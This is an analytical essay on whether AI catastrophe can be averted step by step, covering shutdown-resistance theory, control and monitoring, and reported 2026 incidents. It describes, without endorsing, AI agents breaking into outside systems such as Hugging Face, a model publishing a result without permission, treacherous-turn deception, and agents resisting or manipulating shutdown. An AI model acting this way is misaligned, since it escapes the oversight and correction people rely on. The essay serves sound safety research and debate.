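A commenter suggests that all three projects went off course faster than anyone could correct them. Viking's engineers lost the ability to make corrections, Mars Observer's engineers never saw the leak, and the French misjudged both the German advance and their own response. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would be dangerous for the same reason, and so would a much slower AI that people monitored poorly.

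These cases show that experience, testing and good theory can all fall short together, but they don't show how often that happens, because Yudkowsky chose failures. Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and the landing succeeded. Another commenter points out that both sides in a war get one try, and one of them often wins. An AI might also get only one attempt to seize power, without ever having practised.

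Chernobyl, which Yudkowsky also cites, fits less well. According to a commenter, at least two people had described in classified reports how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities considered a technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the manuals, but the control system did not display the figure operators needed to follow that rule. If this is right, the problem was more a failure to act on a known risk than a lack of knowledge.

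*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a better example of a surprise in the theory itself. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The test caused deaths and serious radiation exposure, but the physicists survived to correct their calculations. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers would not survive a similar surprise.

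Yudkowsky advises engineers to recognise projects that are beyond them. He writes that an aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what a working one would look like. He thinks people understand ageing better than what happens inside a language model.

### Whether weaker systems would give warning

The main objection is that the argument assumes a sudden jump from harmless systems to one that nobody can stop. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher replaces the single Bob with a long series of Bobs. The first do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and others might actually run a town and then a province. For the last Bob to take everyone by surprise, all the earlier ones would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes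 at other tasks. The researcher thinks this is very unlikely, and expects failures to grow along with capability and to show up in real use even if laboratories miss them. People might still ignore these failures, but they would have had many chances to get it right.

The researcher also doubts the book's story of Sable, an AI that, as the researcher understands it, becomes dangerous during sixteen hours of extra computation on 200,000 chips. The researcher does not believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after such a run. The arithmetic of repeated tests partly supports this objection, since hundreds of independent chances to slip would expose even a fairly careful schemer, but not one that had yet to see a reason to scheme.

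Yudkowsky replies that gradual progress may not leave time to learn. He compares it to the German invasion of France, when battalions crossed the border one after another but France could not rebuild its forts between the first and the second. He argues that however many weaker systems come earlier, one will be the first that could win against humanity, and developers will not have tested their monitoring on such a system, even if they improved it after each earlier failure. MIRI's *The Problem* adds a reason to expect AI to spend little time near the human level. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain because the birth canal limits its size, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

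Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to waste the warnings they do get. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so early signs may look minor. A larger disaster would probably come from an AI weaker than superintelligence, and companies could draw the wrong lesson from it. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, a company might say it urgently needed to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

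Even a clear warning is useful only if people can find the cause of the problem. When a fire killed the three crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable wiring fault near a leaking coolant line and made changes. Six of the seven later moon-landing missions succeeded. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers cannot trace faults this way, so they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

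This reply is a large concession, because if visible failures are likely and the problem is that people will handle them badly, better investigation and firmer regulators could give people many useful tries before the critical one. The case for a halt then depends partly on a judgement about companies and governments, and it would weaken if they started to respond well.

Much also depends on how much time gradual progress would allow. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be easy to notice, since it requires growth of about 19% a year. But four years is a short time to solve a difficult research problem, and a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano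 now puts the chance of even this slow takeoff at only 40%.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that better techniques would ever be enough. He argues that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence indefinitely. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, including Yampolskiy's, into their premises.

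He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, developers would have to write the most complex program ever without a single bug, then keep it free of bugs for a century or more while the system learned, modified itself and dealt with hostile people. If a failure killed everyone, nobody could fix the program and try again. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it. A system that modifies itself could also store some of its code where the proof would not cover it.

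These premises, if true, show that nobody can promise permanent control, but not that control will fail. If the chance of losing control is 0.1% every year, the chance of keeping it is about 90% over a century and 37% over a thousand years, and it continues to fall towards zero. But if the chance of losing control is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks add up to only 2%. The chance of never losing control is then about 98%, even though there is still no guarantee.

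To show that failure is inevitable, Yampolskiy would have to show that the risk cannot fall quickly enough. He could plausibly argue that a system that keeps changing will keep producing new dangers, but a capable system that shared its developers' aims might also help remove those dangers. He also requires that the system have no bugs, which is stricter than necessary because people could live with many bugs as long as none led to an irreversible disaster. When he compares controlling an AI to building a perpetual motion machine, he assumes what he needs to prove, because physical law rules out such machines and nobody has found a similar law against controlling an AI.

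If his conclusion is right, nobody should build a superintelligence on the promise of permanent safety, however much research comes first. Those who want to build one would have to say what risk they accept, for how long, and on whose behalf.

Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who expects people to manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree on questions such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

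### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an earlier call for a pause, published a much shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted.

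The early signatories had little else in common. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry also signed. The Future of Life Institute says that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did too. By July 2026 the institute counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

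The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have based this on the finding that only 5% support the current, unregulated development of AI. Someone can want regulation without opposing superintelligence, so the 64% is the better measure of support for the ban.

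Signatories describe their demand differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause campaigners sought in 2023. In practice it would be a ban with no fixed end date, and its length would depend on who decided that scientists had reached a consensus, which the text leaves open.

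People can sign without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone would die, and Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to find the scientific condition too weak. They imagine aliens who will give humanity great wealth if it can make a delivery to another star, and destroy it if it fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's physics would have had overwhelming evidence for their theory and could easily have agreed to launch. The mission would have failed because Newton's laws are inaccurate near the speed of light. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would have refused permission, which is partly why they oppose even a joint international project to build superintelligence. MIRI has instead drafted an international agreement to halt development.

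## The view that AI can be stopped and made safe step by step

The one-try argument depends on a moment when some system first becomes able to defeat everyone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this moment will come. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

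They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society gradually, through people and institutions that have time to adapt. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it does not mean "mundane or predictable" either. Another of their essays, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), has the subtitle "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". That claim is too weak to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system might become impossible to switch off years before it had much effect on the economy. Their case against a critical threshold depends on a separate argument about power.

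### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. By that definition, a model that could outperform every trader on Wall Street has no power over markets until somebody gives it an account. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems from getting power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power somehow, so they work on giving it the right goals.

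They also think the usual comparison between AI and people is unfair to people. Modern humans have much the same brains as prehistoric ones, but can alter the climate because they have better tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI, and find no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They grant that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few important tasks to be like that.

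Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction is now close to failing, since the best bots and a team of professional forecasters finished in a statistical tie on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026. If AI comes to outperform people in more fields, as it does in chess, people who use AI will be only as safe as the AI they rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones, which should work wherever checking an action is much easier than thinking of it.

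### Slow adoption

Organisations decide how much power an AI gets, and in high-stakes work they usually decide slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that newer methods can fail in ways their developers miss. A sepsis-detection tool from Epic, a medical-records software company, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases that doctors haven't yet noticed.

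Even safe and useful inventions take time to spread. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The delay helps with safety because a system has to do well at minor tasks before people trust it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, but a poor one to Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a system hiding its aims would fetch the paperclips properly. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem,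 and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

Slow adoption also does little to protect people from what happens inside an AI company. A hospital might take twenty years to trust a model, even if the developer connects that model to a command line in the first week. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk through control without alignment.

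### Many ordinary defences

Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" to mean something between trusting a model to behave and having a person approve everything it does. They think constant approval turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to less careful competitors. Other fields of engineering offer many alternatives. Access rules can give each system only the permissions it needs. Monitors can alert a person when something unusual happens, circuit breakers can stop a system that crosses a preset limit, and designers can make a system's actions reversible.

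Many of these defences are outside the AI. A model writing a persuasive email has no way to distinguish an advertisement from an attempt to steal passwords, but email filters and browser warnings can still stop the theft. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to work against both misaligned AI and human criminals, because either would have to get past them.

Layered defences add more safety when they fail independently. If a harmful action must get past four defences, each of which independently misses one in ten, one harmful action in 10,000 gets through. But if a single weakness defeats all four in one case out of a hundred, slightly more than one in a hundred gets through, and a fifth defence with the same weakness hardly helps. Such a weakness seldom arises by chance in well-designed systems, but a capable AI might search for one.

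Since some failures will happen, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers for stock markets. The same approach to AI would include rules for reporting accidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for critical infrastructure.

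They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as requiring licences to build it. They think governments could not enforce such policies for long, and that if everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could cause failures everywhere. But they admit that some of what they recommend, including releasing open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

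### Their answer to the events of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real outside systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

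They still put control first. They argue that known methods would have prevented the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that extra money would probably do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. They don't consider control solved, and expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if people invest in it.

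The admission about companies weakens the view more than the others do. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to drive most of the improvement in control, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. If some of the richest companies in the field skipped known precautions, we can't assume that anyone is using good defences just because they exist. OpenAI did respond by changing its testing and monitoring. Other companies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it, but no rule required OpenAI to publish the details it gave, as Newton (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

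### Learning from each release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, is the clearest case by a developer for working step by step. The company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it treated weak systems with great caution as practice, and initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

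Under the step-by-step approach, a company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes the faults, and tests the next model for them. Users and institutions also have time to adapt. Because each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, its new faults should do limited damage, and the fixes should be ready before models can do more serious harm.

Wide use can also reveal faults that small trials miss. A trial of 5,000 sessions has a 99% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in a thousand sessions, but only a 0.5% chance of revealing one that appears once in a million. After release, 100 million sessions would produce about a hundred cases of the rarer fault. Finding faults this way is sensible when each case does little harm, such as a mistaken refund, but not when each case is an attack on a power grid.

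OpenAI recognised such limits, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said it might restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or release only tools the model had made. In 2023 it had already said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

Critics doubted that OpenAI would notice such a shift in time. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, argued that the 2025 post made OpenAI more likely to release models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI objected that the plan for superintelligence relied on unproven assumptions, and said OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them. OpenAI itself had written that nobody had yet proved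 that greater intelligence could be used to align superintelligence.

OpenAI still defends gradual release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods and showed faults in limited internal use that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. This is an example of gradual release working, although OpenAI evaluated its own fixes and had only a few weeks of use to judge them by.

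OpenAI's position has changed in other ways. In September 2026 Sam Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He supported independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing AI did not mean stopping it, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such limits would make little sense if people could always learn from one system how to control the next. OpenAI now seems to accept that there is a level of capability that developers should not exceed, which is close to accepting a critical threshold.

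### LeCun and limits in the design

Yann LeCun expects gradual development to work partly because defenders will have AI too. Koçak and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 interview, report his argument that if an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will be at least as smart and can block the attempt, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that new methods spread quickly through the industry, so no one should keep a decisive lead for long. He adds that past breakthroughs led to countermeasures, and that no single event decided the contest.

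This depends on defenders getting equally good systems in time and on those systems being trustworthy. If every assistant came from the same few companies and shared the same fault, adding more would provide little protection.

LeCun also thinks engineers can build limits into what an AI pursues. Since 2022 he has proposed systems that predict the results of possible actions and choose the action with the lowest total penalty. Engineers would fix some penalties in advance, such as a heavy one for hurting people. He calls such limits guardrails. They would apply to every decision, whereas a language model's good behaviour comes from habits it acquired in training, which may fail in an unfamiliar situation.

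The penalty would still help only if the system predicted the harm and the engineers had described it correctly. Wiener's bottle factory could have had a strict rule against injuring workers and still ruined its owner. The leading models of 2026 were also mostly built using the approach LeCun wants to replace, so their record is little evidence of how well his would work. Nobody has yet built the kind of system he proposes at a dangerous level of capability, and his theory needs the same gradual testing as any other.

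Narayanan and Kapoor warn against training a system by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long period. One game-playing agent trained this way steered its boat in circles to hit the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be more useless than dangerous in the real world, but they encourage research into designs less prone to this behaviour.

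### What this means for timing

If this view is right, developers should spend most of their effort on faults they can already see. They should also keep the previous version of a system ready in case a new one goes wrong, and be wary of basing policy on theories about machines that don't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to planning at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

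They also think early action can do harm. A government that restricted AI to a few companies in order to contain superintelligence would concentrate power, and if superintelligence never came, it would have done so for nothing. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that this objection does not apply to laws about present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

This view sets no final deadline for safety work, but it limits how fast companies can safely build new models. Suppose a company builds a model every two months but needs three months to check each one. After a year it has built six and checked four, and after two years it is four models behind. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) proposes that companies publish how long they take to build and to check each model. He notes that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said that capability was improving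 too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. If they were right, it was already doubtful that checking could keep up with building, as learning step by step requires.

### Failures that people miss or cannot undo

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can recover from it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the incidents of 2026 support what they call the continuity hypothesis. People noticed rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely.

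The early warnings are some evidence for their view. But people learn only about the agents they catch, which are likely to be the clumsy ones. Details of many other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came out only after METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that outsiders can miss a great deal at first but can find much of it later by investigating past incidents. Such investigations will find less if future agents leave fewer traces.

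Recovery is a separate problem, because rolling back a model does not undo what it has already done. In one of the cases OpenAI described in July, its model published a research result without permission. The company quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already used the method. This did no harm, but the company could not have taken back a dangerous result either.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a rogue agent would need a particular means of causing a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that people can strengthen the defences against each. This is persuasive for biological weapons, because making them requires materials that governments can restrict. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, which agents can carry out by themselves, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may help attackers more than defenders there. Their approach helps least against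 dangers that nobody has thought of.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and more evidence might settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The astronomers had seven years to take those measurements, and the asteroid could not change course to mislead them. AI developers may have less time, and the systems they study may be able to mislead them. The philosopher David Thorstad, however, disputes the arguments that an AI would seek power in the first place.

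Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast the median outcome and decline to put probabilities on worse ones, because they think such estimates have no sound basis. A government could accept the forecast and still want protection in case it is wrong. Their advice to stay ready to change course partly allows for this, but a government can follow it only if it already has a way to order a halt and check that companies obey.

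## Whether an AI would resist being switched off

An AI is much easier to stop if it does nothing to prevent it. The main argument that an AI would resist starts from the fact that it cannot reach its goal once it is switched off. This argument does not depend on an instinct for survival, though many people assume that an AI would resist no more than a word processor does unless somebody gave it one.

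### Staying on as a means to an end

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises it as the claim that even a robot that is indifferent between life and death would avoid death if dying would prevent it from finishing its task. Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He says the same of curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, in a passage that Conitzer quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*.

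In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

The argument applies only to systems that understand that people could switch them off and can influence whether that happens. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that meets neither condition. It plays to win, but it has no information about its own off switch and no way to reach it. An agent with a command line and an email account may meet both conditions. Words such as "want" and "prefer" describe how these systems act, and the argument doesn't depend on whether they have feelings.

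### Thorstad's reply

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks Bostrom's inference is hasty, because an agent will not necessarily pursue something that would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He applies the same point to off switches in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Resisting shutdown would then further some of its goals and hinder others. Nobody can predict whether it will resist without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has.

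To pose an existential danger, the agent would also have to resist being switched off when its continued operation would lead to a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would ruin most goals that involve people. This prediction assumes that the agent cares very little about human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh that concern. Thorstad thinks both are strong assumptions that need their own defence.

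He is right that instrumental convergence alone does not establish an existential danger. But an agent that cares about human welfare could still contribute to a catastrophe if it were wrong about the consequences of its actions. It could also resist shutdown out of concern for people, if it judged that they were about to switch off something they needed.

Thorstad also relies on the moral understanding of current models. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model need not interpret a clumsy instruction monstrously, but weaker evidence of how it would act, since agents in recent experiments have often failed to do what they promised.

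### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot considering an action can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

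Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the human knows which.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best because the human will stop the action if it is bad and allow it if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, the robot never gains by disabling its switch. It does strictly better by waiting whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives it useful information.

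Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *q*, which adds 8(1 − *q*) to the value of waiting, and the bad one goes ahead with probability *q*, which subtracts 4*q*. Waiting is therefore worth 8 − 12*q*. Acting at once is still worth 4, so it is the better choice when *q* is above one third.

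That margin depends on how unsure the robot is. If the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*q*, so the robot should bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A superintelligence might see adults in much the same way, and the more it learned about what they wanted, the less it would gain by asking.

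People may do better than a fixed error rate implies, because they tend to take more care when more is at stake. In the paper's model of human error, the chance that the human permits an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a more error-prone human. With β at 10, she would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time and wrongly permit the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

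Later papers describe the same basic trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a fallible human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough in that case, as the example with *q* above one third shows.

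The game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human. A robot with some other goal would learn nothing useful from the human's decision, and waiting would only give her a chance to stop it. The result therefore suggests how to build a safe agent, but it does not predict how an agent will behave if training has given it different aims. Developers do not know how to train an agent that reliably has the aim the game assumes.

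### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers agents that have preferences about outcomes. Following earlier work by Soares and colleagues, he defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. He proves three theorems that suggest this problem is hard.

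In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that people will press the button, and that it could lower this to 1% or raise it to 90%. If it even slightly prefers the outcome where the button isn't pressed, it will lower the chance. If it prefers the outcome where the button is pressed, it will raise the chance. That is also a problem, because nobody wants an agent that manipulates people into switching it off.

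The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are consistent, and that it likes better odds of an outcome it prefers. Useful agents will probably meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button and has no objection to interfering in itself. These two assumptions are easier to question.

This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem explains why a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run or a long run, and discover from zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it can compare every pair of outcomes and has no preference between five facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer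 four facts in a long run to five in a short one. By the same reasoning, each short outcome can tie with at most one long outcome, so the agent is neutral about at most six of the 36 possible pairs. Each preference about the other thirty or more is a possible reason to influence the button.

An agent that interferes with its shutdown button uses time and computing power that it could have spent on its work. In his third theorem, Thornley proves that an agent that is even slightly patient will sometimes accept a worse result now in order to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful for long projects.

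Thorstad replies that an agent may prefer to keep running and yet prefer to stop if someone asks. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing, but it would also rather obey than disobey. A request to shut down also gives the agent evidence that continuing could do serious harm. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind defying them, which contradicts the assumption that it has no objection to interfering with a shutdown apart from the consequences.

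Thornley discusses training an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but he doubts anyone could be confident of the result. "Interfering" covers many acts, from cutting a wire to flattering an operator, and developers cannot yet look inside a model to confirm that the dislike is strong enough and covers every such act. Thorstad answers that an agent would need this training only if it were otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who begged it to stop.

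That answer is persuasive for an agent that has already received a clear request, but less so for one that acts before anyone has asked for anything. A dog that obeys every command may still learn to eat things when its owner isn't looking. Similarly, an agent could prevent the request from ever being made, without disobeying any request it did receive.

### What training leaves open

Thornley takes an agent's preferences as given. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what training would lead an agent to prefer. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end fitted that training equally well. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

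Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in a completely new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Many possible goals fit its training, and some of them would lead it to shut down. Suppose that, in one of those goals, the value of being shut down is swapped with the value of another state that the agent could return to again and again. The new goal fits the training just as well, because training never covered either state. But it would lead the agent to carry on, since the agent can collect the higher value repeatedly.

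If there are *n* states of this kind, then for every goal best served by shutdown, at least *n* are best served by avoiding it. Avoiding shutdown is therefore the better choice for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the possible goals, which is half for one such state, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal at random from all those that fit. The world has finitely many states and actions, no state has a negative value, and the agent gives the future a lot of weight. Finally, the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. The assumption about negative values matters because an agent that expected only negative value from continuing would have a good reason to stop.

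Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that an AI's goal is chosen at random. He imagines someone who finds an unattended pet albino snake. That person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. Having many other options does not make walking away unlikely, because the person has learned from other situations that theft is wrong. Modern models also apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

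This objection seems right about today's language models. If training gave them no guidance in new situations, they would obey shutdown requests far less often than they do in tests. The result is better read as a warning about what happens where training gives no guidance. It is uncertain how much training would guide a superintelligence, because it would have some options that no earlier system had. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training would probably improve safety.

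### Agents that are indifferent to how long they run

Thornley's second theorem assumes that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), he later proposed dropping this assumption and training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer a short run that finds five facts to one that finds four, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one. In an uncertain world, it would treat its probability of being shut down at each moment as fixed and do the best it could, like a person who was certain that nothing could change the date of their death.

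Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train agents that would not resist being switched off. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and each grid had a button that made the run last longer. An agent repeated the same grid many times without remembering earlier attempts, and earned less for choosing a length it had chosen in more than half of those attempts. With the paper's settings, an agent that chose the long run in its first two attempts would get 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it again, and 1.11 times for choosing the short one. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

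Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on neutrality (how evenly they chose between lengths) and usefulness (the share of available coins they collected in the length they chose). On new grids, two kinds of agent scored about 0.75 on both. A language model answering written versions of the puzzle scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. A later summary, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, adds a harder test in which models could give something up to influence when shutdown came. The training roughly halved the average probability of doing so, from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model, which still leaves a good deal of interference.

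The training has a drawback that this usefulness score doesn't measure. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent presses the button to get the long run and collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both get the maximum score because each collects everything available in the run it has. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. With two possible lengths, it never loses more than half of the available value, but with ten it could lose up to 90%. Thorstad compares it to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes.

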